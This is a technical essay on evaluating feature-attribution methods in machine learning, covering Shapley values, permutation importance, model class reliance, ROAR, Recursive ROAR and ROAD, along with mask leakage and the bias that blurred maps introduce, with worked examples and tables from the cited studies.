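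Changing the model also helped. Chen and colleagues fitted an Elastic Net, which adds a penalty on squared weights and so tends to spread weight across correlated genes. Its interventional ranking recovered more true genes than the Lasso's. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the quantities for the observational version took six hours on a laptop. A biologist who wants credit spread across correlated genes can therefore choose a model that spreads weight this way and explain that model faithfully.

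Observational credit is only as "true to the data" as the model is. If f gives the true average of the label for every input, then averaging f over the missing features gives the true average of the label given the known features. The credit then depends only on the data. If f has learned something false, the observational version spreads that mistake over all the correlated features. The three studies used only linear models or logistic regression, and Chen and colleagues leave more complicated models to future work. They recommend the interventional version for most uses of explainable AI, since most users want to understand the model.

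### Shuffling a feature or leaving it out

Statisticians have their own versions of both measures, usually for a whole dataset instead of a single prediction. Leave-one-covariate-out importance, which Lei, G'Sell and colleagues proposed in a general form in 2018, compares a model trained on all the features (also called covariates) with a new one trained without one of them. ROAR does something similar with pixels. Model reliance, as Fisher and colleagues define it, keeps the model and scrambles the feature's values. A third option also keeps the model but redraws the feature from values that fit the other features.

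The table applies all three to the earlier linear model, f = x1 + 2x2 + 3x3, with a correlation of 0.9 between x2 and x3. It gives the rise in mean squared error, assuming the label is f plus independent noise.

| What happens to the feature | Model that predicts | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled among all cases | f | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Redrawn to fit the other features | f | 2 | 1.52 | 3.42 |
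| Left out | New model | 1 | 0.76 | 1.71 |

Shuffling makes x2 four times as important as x1, which matches the ratio of their squared weights. The other two measures put x2 below x1 because x3 already contains most of what x2 could add. Observational Shapley values do the opposite, although they too are supposed to reflect the data. They divide credit for shared information between x2 and x3, whereas leaving out one feature at a time gives neither any credit for it. Someone searching for genes should therefore be careful with leave-one-out scores, since a true gene with a close copy would score close to zero.

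Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, a revision of *Please Stop Permuting Features*, advise against the kind of shuffling in the first row because it forces the model to extrapolate, or predict where it had little or no training data. The random forest in the earlier version made an irrelevant feature look important because a forest fills an empty region with averages of the nearest training cases, which can also differ in that feature. Neural networks' predictions become erratic instead. When they trained 100 small networks on correlated data, the predictions varied much more away from the data than near it, and this variation can make a feature look important.

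They conclude that measuring importance properly takes at least one more model. This can be a new predictor trained without the feature, or with the feature shuffled in the training data too, or it can be a model of how the feature depends on the others, which is needed to redraw it. For linear models fitted by least squares, they prove that redrawing the feature and leaving it out give approximately the same result apart from a factor of two, as in the table. In their simulations, their alternatives to ordinary shuffling also ranked the features in the same order for random forests and neural networks, up to random variation.

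They then predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features with a random forest. Temperature looked important when they shuffled it for the existing forest, but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and trained a new one. They warn that an analyst who selects features by the usual shuffling measure might keep temperature and discard the year, which could harm later analysis. This is good advice for choosing which data to collect, but the retraining result does not show that the original forest made little use of temperature. A new forest can probably get much of the same information from the season and the month, while the original may have relied on temperature itself.

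Extrapolation cannot be the only reason the measures disagree. In the table, f is correct everywhere, even for combinations of x2 and x3 that never occur, so its predictions for shuffled inputs contain no extrapolation error. Shuffling still gives x2 a score of 8, while leaving it out gives 0.76, because shuffling measures how strongly f responds to x2 and leaving it out measures how much x2 adds to what x3 already provides.

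The method of Borgonovo and colleagues makes this easy to see, because it removes most of the extrapolation without training a new predictor. They convert each feature to a scale on which it has a normal distribution and predict it from the other features. They then shuffle the prediction errors among the cases, add them back and return to the original scale. Without the conversion, shuffling the errors still put some points outside the range of the data when two evenly distributed features were correlated at 0.95. They prove that, with the conversion, the new points follow the same distribution as the old ones if the features depend on each other in the way correlated normal variables do.

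This method always gives a score of zero to a feature that f ignores, since changing the feature cannot change the output. In that respect the method is truer to the model than observational Shapley values or leaving a feature out. But a feature that f uses heavily can also score close to zero if the other features determine its value. Borgonovo and colleagues judge their measures by the biologist's standard, which is how well they identify the variables that matter in the process that generated the data. A measure could describe f perfectly and still fail this standard because f had missed an important variable.

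### What an equally accurate model reveals

*Permutation feature importance*, a page in the manual for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, tells users to draw conclusions only about the model they have inspected. A feature that a poor model makes little use of may be highly predictive for a better one. The problem is harder when a second model is just as good as the first.

Fisher and colleagues deal with this case by studying all the good models at once. They choose a class of models, such as all linear ones, and a reference model that sets the standard. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of the reference. They took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in this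 set:

model class reliance = [min MR(f), max MR(f)], over all f in the Rashomon set

MR is a ratio of losses, so 1 means no reliance and 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss. No good model depends much on the feature if the top of the range is low, and every good model depends heavily on it if the bottom is high.

Suppose again that x1 and x2 are always equal, and that the label matches them 90% of the time. A model that outputs x1 is wrong in 10% of cases, or 50% once x1 is scrambled, so its reliance on x1 is 5. A model that outputs x2 is also wrong in 10% of cases, but its reliance on x1 is 1. The range for the most accurate models runs from 1 to 5. Someone who trains a second model and finds that it does not use x1 has learned nothing about whether the first one does, even though the two models agree on every unscrambled case. If the range had run from 4.8 to 5, the second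 model's reliance on x1 would have been a good estimate of the first's.

The same reasoning applies to a model retrained without a feature. If it matches f's accuracy, a model can be good without using the feature, so the bottom of the range is no higher than 1. f's own reliance on the feature may still fall anywhere in the range.

If the retrained model does worse than f, the result is more useful, because it can establish a minimum for f's reliance on what was masked, though not a maximum. Running f on masked inputs is one way of predicting labels from them, so f cannot do better than the best possible model for those inputs. If f has an accuracy of 90% on full inputs, and the best possible model reaches 80% on masked ones, f must lose at least 10 points under the same masking. It may lose far more, as in the earlier example, where model A lost 40.

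The minimum is valid only under two conditions. First, the comparison has to start from f's own accuracy, because another model's accuracy on full inputs may depend on information that f never used. Second, the retrained model has to be close to the best possible one. If it was trained badly, it may do worse on masked inputs than f would, and the supposed minimum is then too high.

Fisher and colleagues applied their range to COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They could not inspect the model because its owner keeps the details secret. Instead, they used criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to fit a flexible class of models to the COMPAS scores, and calculated how much the accurate ones could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score.

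They state that this conclusion assumes their class of models contains at least one accurate model that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, though COMPAS itself need not belong to the class. Checking this directly would require running COMPAS on altered records. The assumption would be easier to defend for a network like the ones in ROAR, because the researcher can include the network's own architecture in the class. However, finding the lowest and highest reliance among all accurate neural networks remains an open computational problem.

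## When the removed information survives in other features

Madsen and colleagues illustrate redundancy with a film review: "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose a model classifies it as positive because of the word "great". A faithful attribution ranks "great" first, so the test masks it, but a new model trained on the masked reviews can learn the sentiment from "liked". Accuracy barely falls even though the attribution was right.

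Flat curves like this occur in practice. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports ROAR results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For three attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

Such a curve may mean that the attribution is bad and ranks highly features that never mattered to f, or that it is good and ranks highly features that f depends on but a new model can replace with others. In both cases the conditional mutual information I(Y; X_S | X_rest) is close to zero, either because X_S contains no information about the label or because X_rest contains the same information. The curve cannot distinguish these cases because, for a given mask, it is the same whichever model is being explained, as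 with models A and B.

Hooker and colleagues expected redundancy among features to cause a sharp drop in accuracy, but such a drop does not prove redundancy, because the worst possible ranking of the features in their artificial data produced a curve of the same shape.

### Recursive ROAR

To remove the leftover copies, Madsen and colleagues recompute the attribution after each retraining, which is affordable for smaller text models. Their test, Recursive ROAR, has five steps:

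1. Train a model on the full texts and compute the attribution for every text.
2. Mask the 10% of tokens (words or pieces of words) that rank highest.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and record its performance.
4. Compute the attribution again, this time for the new model, and mask another 10%. Tokens that are already masked stay masked.
5. Repeat until nothing is left.

In the film review, the second model relies on "liked", so a faithful attribution for that model ranks "liked" first and the next round removes it. Madsen and colleagues therefore rule out surviving information as an explanation for a flat curve. If performance is not significantly below that of models trained on randomly masked texts, they conclude that the attribution method is not faithful.

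They tested an LSTM, a network that reads a text in order, with an attention layer that gives each word a weight. They also tested RoBERTa, a language model already trained on general text that needs only fine-tuning for each task. The eight datasets covered the sentiment of film reviews (SST and IMDB), diagnoses from hospital records (Diabetes and Anemia), whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and questions about artificial stories (three bAbI tasks). They trained with five random seeds. They compared the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients and, for the LSTM only, the attention weights.

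To get one number per curve, they compare areas. Let b be the performance under random masking, p the performance under the attribution's masking, and b_end the performance when everything is masked. Their score, the relative area between curves (RACU), is

RACU = area between b and p / area between b and b_end

An attribution no better than random scores 0. An attribution would score about 100% if its first masking step reduced performance to the fully masked level. A negative score means that masking the top-ranked tokens reduced performance less than random masking did.

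| Dataset | LSTM, attention | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| bAbI, task 3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so nobody can recommend one method in general. Integrated Gradients, for example, is the best method on SNLI with RoBERTa, but it is worse than random on SNLI with the LSTM and the worst method on the third bAbI task. Recursion also changed some results. On Diabetes, where the records are long and repetitive, the plain gradient counted as faithful only in the recursive version, for both kinds of model.

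The negative scores are harder to interpret, because mask leakage can cause them too. Madsen and colleagues computed each attribution for the correct label. If the word "bad" is strong evidence for a negative review, the test masks it in negative reviews, so any "bad" that remains visible points to a positive one. They saw performance rise slightly at 60% masking for RoBERTa on the third bAbI task, which is where the −27.9 comes from. They argue that leakage can only make a method look less faithful than it is. Comparisons between methods are still in doubt, since one may leak more than another.

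Recursion in steps of 10% also leaves some redundancy, because the same model ranks every token within a step. With RoBERTa and Integrated Gradients on Diabetes, performance was 65% after masking about 51 tokens in one step, but 55% after masking only ten tokens one at a time, with a new model after each. The score therefore depends partly on how often the test switches to a new model.

### What a sequence of models says about the first

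The film review also shows a drawback of recursion. "Liked" moves to the top of the ranking in the second round because the second model uses it, though the first model may never have done so. According to the code's instructions, copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms, the recursive option computes attributions from the model trained at the previous masking level, whereas ordinary ROAR always uses the model trained on unmasked data. With steps of 10%, f's attributions fully determine only the first masked dataset.

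Model A from the two-feature example outputs x1, which matches the label 90% of the time, and ignores x2, which matches it 80% of the time. If we add a third feature, x3, that is a coin toss unrelated to the label, a faithful attribution for A gives all the credit to x1 and ranks x2 and x3 equal last. Recursive ROAR masks x1 and retrains, which produces a new model that outputs x2. A faithful attribution for that model ranks x2 first.

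The table compares three attribution methods, with one feature masked per round. Every curve starts at an accuracy of 0.9 and ends at 0.5. Random masking lowers accuracy to 0.87 after one feature and 0.73 after two.

| Which model the method explains correctly | Order of masking | Accuracy, one masked | Accuracy, two masked | RACU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and the retrained model | x1, x2, x3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 37.5% |
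| Only A | x1, x3, x2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0% |
| Only the retrained model | x2, x1, x3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 25% |

The first two methods explain A equally well, and their scores differ only because of how they explain a model that reads x2. The third method is wrong about A, since it gives the top rank to a feature that A ignores, but it still scores 25% because it correctly explains the model trained after x2 is removed. The last two rows would mislead someone deciding which method to trust for A.

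The first method could score 0% under ordinary ROAR too, because its attribution for A leaves x2 tied with the useless x3, as in the decision stump example. Recursion raises the score to 37.5%, though the explanation of A has not changed.

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that retraining makes it impossible to evaluate a specific trained model and that their test evaluates the architecture instead. They later tried to remove this limitation by training models to accept masks. They also suggest that their confidence intervals indicate what to expect from an individual model. But these intervals are for an average over five runs, and individual runs usually vary more than their average. On the third bAbI task, the interval for RoBERTa's average performance on unmasked text stretches from 61% to about 88%, so the five models were probably not interchangeable even before any masking.

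A method's score over a sequence of models can still be useful, for example to a team that will train many similar classifiers and wants to know which attribution method usually finds the informative words. It doesn't meet the needs of someone who has to explain a single decision by one of those classifiers.

### Small sets of pixels that are enough

How much a retrained model can differ from f depends on how many separate sets of features would support accurate predictions. Photographs contain a great many such sets. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its original answer, until only 5% of the pixels remained. A ResNet18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, classified 94.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly from these remaining pixels,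 compared with about 95.2% for whole images. People shown such images classified 19% correctly.

One of ROAR's reviewers had asked whether two networks trained from different random seeds use the same pixels. Carter and colleagues ran a test that comes close to answering this. They used one ResNet18 to choose the remnants, then gave them to a second ResNet18 trained on the same data, which reached only 25.8% accuracy. Two other image networks, a ResNet20 and a VGG16, reached 29.2% and 27.5%. New networks trained on the same remnants reached about 95%. A retrained network can therefore do very well with pixels that are not enough for an existing network of the same design.

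The 25.8% result shows that even if a new network can classify these pixels, a given network may not. It doesn't prove that the second network ignores them in ordinary photographs, because an image that is 95% blank is unfamiliar to that network and the search picked masks that suited the first one.

Carter and colleagues conclude that the remnants contain real statistical patterns in the data, because networks of other architectures can learn from them. Their figures suggest another effect as well. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of new networks.

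| Training and test images | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| 5% of pixels, chosen with a ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| 5% of pixels, chosen with a ResNet18 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| 5% of pixels, chosen with a VGG16 | 92.1 | 92.6 | 92.6 |

Accuracy on the remaining pixels hardly depends on which network is trained on them, but it tracks the accuracy of the network that chose them. A ResNet20 is more accurate with the 5% of pixels chosen by a ResNet18 than with the whole image. Discarding pixels adds no information about the label, so the choice of pixels probably conveys the ResNet18's prediction. Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the predicted class instead of the true one to avoid leaking the true label where the network was wrong, but the two classes are the same in 95% of cases.

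Random pixels give cleaner evidence of redundancy, because their positions reveal nothing. New networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image classified 50% to 54% of the images correctly, while networks trained on whole images were at chance, about 10%, on the same inputs. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 64.5% after training on a random tenth of the pixels, close to the 63.53% that Hooker and colleagues found for ResNet-50. An image's pixels can be randomly divided into ten such tenths, with no overlap, and each supports about that accuracy. A network trained on whole images reaches 77.2% and could be relying on almost any mixture of these sets.

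Networks trained on remnants also behave differently from f on whole images. A ResNet18 trained on the selected 5% of pixels classified only 21% of whole images correctly. Carter and colleagues point out that whole images are unfamiliar to such a network, and that it may not rely on the same features as one trained on whole images. The second point applies to ROAR's scoring models too, since they also learn only from masked images.

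### Dogs, birds and backgrounds

The redundancy discussed so far was in the data, and it was unclear how much of it any one network used. A dataset from *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) allows a more direct check. It places every bird on a picture of the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images then told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to use the background, and they graded attribution methods against an ideal map that attributes the prediction entirely to the background.

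Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on the same dataset and also tested it on the animals. It was highly accurate on the animal alone, on the background alone and on both together, though they give no figures. The background is therefore enough for the model, but the model may still use the animal, so an attribution that gives the animal some credit may well be correct.

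This check keeps the model fixed. It also avoids much of the usual trouble with unfamiliar inputs because the model succeeded on them, and unfamiliarity can easily explain failure but rarely explains high accuracy. Outlines remain a concern because, as Zhou and colleagues note, a background with a dog-shaped hole still shows that there was a dog. The 97% figure does not have this problem, since those scenes never contained an animal.

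Training on redundant data can also produce a model that uses only one of the available features. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes an example with two classes and one training image per class. Each image contains one object at the centre and another near the edge, and either object is enough to identify the class. The trained model classified both images correctly from the edge objects alone, but only one of the two from the centre objects alone, which is no better than guessing.

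These two models would look alike after retraining because accuracy stays high in both cases. A new model can learn to use the animals when the backgrounds are removed, or the objects at the centre when those near the edge are removed. However, the original dog-and-bird model did not need the background, while the other original model did need the objects near the edge.

A deletion test can mislead even when the model is kept fixed. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 if either of two features is 1. When both are 1, masking either one alone doesn't change the output, so the test rates whichever feature it masks first as useless. The dog-and-bird model probably behaves similarly. To see that it uses both the animal and the background, a researcher has to mask each separately and then both together. A ranking that masks features in a single order skips one of those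 comparisons.

Zhou and colleagues solve this problem by removing the redundancy from the data. In a two-class problem, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, so that no model can expect an accuracy above max(r, 1 − r) from the original content of the images. They then add an artifact, such as a watermark, that depends on the new label. With r = 0.5, the original content does not help predict the label, so a model with 95% accuracy must be using the watermark. Every accurate model therefore relies heavily on the watermark, in Fisher and colleagues' sense, and the performance of other models is some evidence about f in this case.

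They trained 100 networks this way on photographs of similar bird species, using five kinds of artifact, and 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five attribution methods they tested consistently assigned nearly all the credit to the altered region. The best, SHAP, assigned it 69% on average when the region covered 40% of the image. These networks were trained on altered photographs with random labels, so a method that fails on them could still do better on a network trained on ordinary photographs.

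## Blurred attribution maps that score better while saying less about the model

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours. A new network can therefore learn to infer scattered masked pixels from the visible ones around them, but it has far fewer visible pixels nearby to use when the same number are masked in one solid patch. An attribution method can thus score better in ROAR by marking solid patches, whether or not f relies on them.

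Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that this is easy to exploit. They blurred heatmaps from ordinary attribution methods and ran ROAR on the blurred versions. The scores generally improved, even though blurring a heatmap requires no access to f or to the photograph and so cannot reveal anything new about f.

### What processing a map cannot add

The argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Anything computed from a signal alone contains no more information about the signal's source than the signal does. For example, a photocopy of a letter cannot contain facts about the writer that are missing from the letter.

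Song and colleagues apply the theorem to ROAR with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. The photograph X and the explainer E (an attribution method applied to f) determine the map A. The photograph and the map then determine the masked photograph X′. Blurring adds a second branch, in which A alone determines the blurred map Ã, and X and Ã determine another masked photograph. For any given photograph, the theorem states that

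I(E; A | X) ≥ I(E; Ã | X)

To prove it, we can split the information that the two maps jointly contain about E in two ways:

I(E; A | X) + I(E; Ã | A, X) = I(E; Ã | X) + I(E; A | Ã, X)

The second term on the left is zero because we can compute Ã from A without knowing E. The last term on the right cannot be negative, which gives the inequality. In this graph the model is fixed and the attribution method varies, but the proof is the same if we fix the method and vary the model.

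ROAR's score depends on a different quantity, I(X′; Y), the information about the label that remains in the masked photographs. The score is better when less remains. But masking with a map can remove a lot of information about the label even if the map contains little information about f.

As a small counterexample, suppose model A outputs x1, which matches the label 90% of the time, and model B outputs x2, which matches it 80% of the time. We toss a coin to choose which model to explain, and use a faithful attribution that ranks x1 first for A and x2 first for B. The ranking identifies the model, so it contains one bit of information about it. If we then replace every ranking with "x1 first", the ranking is always the same and contains zero bits.

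| Explained model | Feature that the faithful ranking masks | Accuracy after retraining | Feature that the processed ranking masks | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x1 | 0.8 | x1 | 0.8 |
| B | x2 | 0.9 | x1 | 0.8 |

Lower accuracy counts as a better score, so the processed ranking does as well as the faithful one for A and better for B. The rule was not chosen blindly, since "x2 first" would have done worse, but it relies on a fact about the data, that x1 predicts the label better. Blurring similarly relies on nearby pixels in photographs being alike.

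The theorem limits the information in the maps, but it does not rank the masks made from them by how much information they contain. In an earlier version of the paper, Song and colleagues also claim that the photographs masked with the blurred map cannot contain more information about the explainer than those masked with the original map. This does not follow, because the test discards everything but the pixels above a cut-off, and processing the map can change what gets discarded. For example, suppose the scores of three features are (3, 2, 1) for one model and (3, 1, 2) for another, and the test masks the top feature. Both maps give the same mask, so we cannot tell from the mask which model it came from. If we first set the first feature's score to zero, the test masks the second feature for one model and the third for the other, so we can now tell the models apart.

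### Scattered pixels, solid blocks and blurred maps

Song and colleagues chose blurring after comparing two kinds of random mask on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. One covers randomly chosen pixels, and the other covers a single randomly placed rectangle. Neither depends on any network or on the photograph's content. The table gives the accuracy of networks retrained on the masked images.

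| Share of the image masked | Random pixels | One random block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7556 | 0.6586 |
| 30% | 0.7269 | 0.4384 |
| 50% | 0.7099 | 0.2815 |
| 70% | 0.6772 | 0.1705 |
| 90% | 0.6195 | 0.0533 |

With 90% of the pixels masked at random, a visible pixel remains about every three pixels in each direction, so the network gets something like a coarse copy of the whole photograph. Masking a block of the same area leaves only part of the photograph, which may not include the bird. If these masks came from two attribution methods, ROAR would rate the block method as far better, though neither mask contains any information about f.

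In the original ROAR results, the clear winners, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, may also owe some of their lead over the random ranking to solid masks. They seemed to remove whole objects, while neither control, random pixels or the Sobel filter, produces large solid patches. However, a mask that covers the object also removes what a classifier most needs. A random block of the same size would have been a harder control to beat.

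For the main experiment, Song and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and ResNet50 networks on CUB-200, starting from weights already trained on ImageNet. The attribution methods included plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, VarGrad and Grad-CAM, mostly with squared scores. They masked 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels and averaged each result over five runs.

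They tried two filters on the maps. A Gaussian filter replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it, here with a standard deviation of one pixel. Max-pooling replaces each score with the highest score in the surrounding square of 3 by 3 pixels. Both filters generally lowered the accuracy of the retrained networks, though the size of the effect varied with the dataset, the attribution method and the share of pixels masked, and was largest on CUB-200. Only Grad-CAM showed no consistent change, probably because its maps already have such a low resolution that a slight blur hardly alters them.

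Attribution methods that produced blurrier maps also tended to score better. Song and colleagues measured blurriness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values and is therefore low for a blurry map. For each dataset and share of masked pixels, they fitted a straight line predicting accuracy after retraining from the methods' total variation. Without any added blur, total variation accounted for between 83% and 96% of the variance in accuracy (R² of 0.83 to 0.96). This is only a correlation across a handful of methods, and faithful maps might also be smooth if networks rely on whole objects. The blurring experiment is better evidence because it changes the blurriness of a map while keeping the method and the network the same.

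### Whether blurring makes a map worse

None of this proves that the blurred maps are less faithful. The inequality allows the two sides to be equal, and a Gaussian blur can in principle be undone if the computer stores the values precisely enough, though max-pooling permanently discards detail.

A map can also become more useful without gaining information. A post on the blog lydianottingham describes a similar objection by Xu and colleagues, who point out that unlimited computation could recover a plain text from its encrypted version. Decryption adds no information, but it makes the information much easier to use. A deletion test makes very limited use of a map, since its result depends only on which scores are highest. Suppose f relies about equally on every pixel of a bird's beak, but the attribution method gives each pixel a score with a large random error. Averaging nine scores with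 independent errors reduces the typical error to a third, so the blurred map may pick out the beak better than the original.

In that case ROAR would correctly score the blurred map higher. But this defence cannot explain the random masks' scores, because a random block doesn't estimate anything about f and so has no errors to average out. Solid masks have an advantage even when they contain no information about the model. When blurring improves the score of a real attribution map, the cause may be this advantage, reduced noise, or both, and the ROAR score does not separate them.

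### Reading the class from the mask

Mask leakage usually pushes the score the other way, because a retrained network that can read the label from the mask stays accurate and makes the attribution look worse than it is. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse this with an identity:

I(X′; C) = I(C; X′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | X′)

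Here C is the class, M is the mask and X′ is the image after the test has filled in the masked pixels. The left side determines the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. Rong and colleagues want the test to measure the first term on the right, which they call the feature information. It is what the image reveals about the class beyond what the mask does. The second term, the mask information, is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The third term, which they call the mitigator, is what the mask would still reveal to someone who had already seen the filled-in image, and it offsets the mask information.

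Their example has two classes: in one, an object is on the left of the image, and in the other, it is on the right. A good attribution marks the object, so the test masks it. Suppose the two classes are equally common, the mask covers the object completely, and the background is the same everywhere. The remaining pixels reveal nothing about the class, so the feature information is zero. The mask reveals the class perfectly, which amounts to one bit. If the test fills the hole with grey, the hole is visible in the image, so the mask adds no information beyond the image itself. The mitigator is then zero, and the full bit about the class remains. A retrained network can reach 100% accuracy by checking which side the grey patch is on, so a perfect attribution gets the worst possible score.

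If the test instead fills the hole so well that nobody can find it, all the images look alike. Someone who had seen the image could still learn the class from the mask, so the mitigator rises to one bit and cancels the mask information. Accuracy falls to 50%, as it should.

To measure how much real masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without pixel values. On masks from Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images. They also trained a small network to tell filled-in pixels from original ones, and this network made almost no mistakes when the fill colour was fixed. The grey fill is therefore close to the worst case, in which the mitigator is zero.

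Changing the fill while keeping the masks the same gives better evidence of how much a network relies on the mask when it also sees pixels. High accuracy from the masks alone does not show this.

### Filling holes from their neighbours

Rong and colleagues propose a fill that makes the mask harder to see. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. When adjacent pixels are missing, their values depend on each other, so they solve for all of them together. They then add a little noise so that a network cannot identify the filled pixels from their exact averages. This works fairly well because the correlation between direct neighbours in CIFAR-10 is 0.89. They also tried a generative network, which hid the mask better but sometimes added false details, such as new patterns on a dog's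 coat.

Their test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), uses this fill and computes its score with the original network f again, without retraining, so the score measures reliance. ROAD took about 33 seconds for one attribution method, while ROAR took 65 minutes.

The table gives the percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after masking the pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad. The original network's accuracy on intact images is about 84.5%.

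| Scoring model and fill | 10% masked | 50% masked | 90% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| New network, fixed colour | 74.9 | 75.0 | 65.2 |
| New network, neighbour average | 69.7 | 67.5 | 60.4 |
| Original network, fixed colour | 44.1 | 14.7 | 10.9 |
| Original network, neighbour average (ROAD) | 67.7 | 45.6 | 24.6 |

With a fixed fill colour, the retrained network does as well with half the pixels missing as with a tenth missing. A poor attribution or redundancy can produce a flat curve like this, but here the mask also contributes, because filling the missing pixels with a neighbour average instead lowers accuracy by 7.5 points when 50% are missing. The average is computed from the visible pixels, so apart from the noise, it changes only how easily the network can find the mask and use the remaining pixels. Switching from the fixed colour to the neighbour average also moved Integrated Gradients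 with SmoothGrad from last to first among the four Integrated Gradients variants.

Rong and colleagues compared rankings of eight attribution methods under different versions of the test. The table gives the rank correlation between pairs of rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. "Top first" means the test masks the highest-ranked pixels first, and "bottom first" means it masks the lowest-ranked first.

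| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, fixed colour | CIFAR-10, neighbour average | Food-101, fixed colour | Food-101, neighbour average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New and original network, top first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| New and original network, bottom first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| Top first and bottom first, new network | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Top first and bottom first, original network | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |

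Rong and colleagues conclude that retraining is unnecessary because the retrained and original networks rank the methods in much the same order once the fill hides the mask. The first two rows support this for both datasets. The claim that ROAD gives consistent results in both removal orders holds only for CIFAR-10. On Food-101, the two orders no longer agree when the methods are scored with the original network, as in ROAD. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and note that the methods' curves are often so close on this dataset that small differences can change the ranking.

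Similar rankings also don't mean that the two networks respond similarly. With half the pixels masked, the original network scores 45.6% and the retrained one 67.5%, so the original still depends on many pixels that a retrained network can do without. Agreement with a retrained network doesn't show that ROAD ranks attributions by faithfulness either, since the two tests may share a bias.

### Which bias comes from retraining

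Blur is a likely candidate for a shared bias. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, both filters tended to improve the scores, as they had with ROAR. If they ran ROAD as Rong and colleagues designed it, retraining cannot be the cause, because ROAD doesn't retrain. But they describe how they trained networks for these runs and never state that they skipped retraining. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024), which shares an author with the blurring study, describes ROAD as a test that retrains. The ROAD results are therefore weaker evidence about a fixed network than they first appear.

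There is still good reason to expect the bias in a fixed network. ROAD fills a scattered missing pixel from visible neighbours on all sides, and the result is usually close to the original. In the middle of a large hole, it can only spread colours inward from the edges, which leaves a smooth smudge. The fill therefore restores much of what a scattered mask removes but little of what a solid mask removes, before the image reaches any network. In ROAR, the new network has to learn to make up for the missing pixels, whereas in ROAD the fill makes up for some of them.

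A network can learn to read the class from the mask only by training on masked images. Without that training, it can't have learned that a grey patch on the left means one class and a patch on the right means the other. At most, it can respond to a hole that resembles something it already knows, such as one shaped like a dog. ROAD's fill reduces this remaining risk, and keeping f fixed prevents the network from learning to infer the class from the masks.

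Changing how the test removes information does not necessarily prevent such learning. Park and colleagues object to masking whole pixels because accuracy may not fall until every informative pixel is gone. If a retrained network fails only when two informative features are both removed, maps that score them (1, 2) and (2, 1) get the same result, even if one map is more accurate. Their test instead subtracts the attribution map from the image in increasing amounts. But a network retrained on these images can learn to recognise the subtracted pattern, so they use a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to make the images look natural again. They still train a new network for scoring, so their test does not solve the problem of the second model.

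Blurring may also reduce leakage, since it removes fine outlines from the mask. This could account for some of the improvement Song and colleagues found in ROAR, because a network that can no longer recognise an outline will be less accurate. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the random masks on CUB-200 contain no information about the class, and solid blocks still lowered accuracy much more than scattered pixels did.

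### What remains of a ROAR ranking

The 2026 abstract of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* claims only that a better ROAR ranking is not by itself evidence that a map contains more information about the model. Many of the rankings may still be right. If two methods produce equally blurry maps and one scores much better, blur does not explain the difference. A faithful method may also produce smooth maps and deserve its good score. Song and colleagues recommend reporting possible sources of bias, such as total variation, next to the scores, but they do not advise against using ROAR or ROAD.

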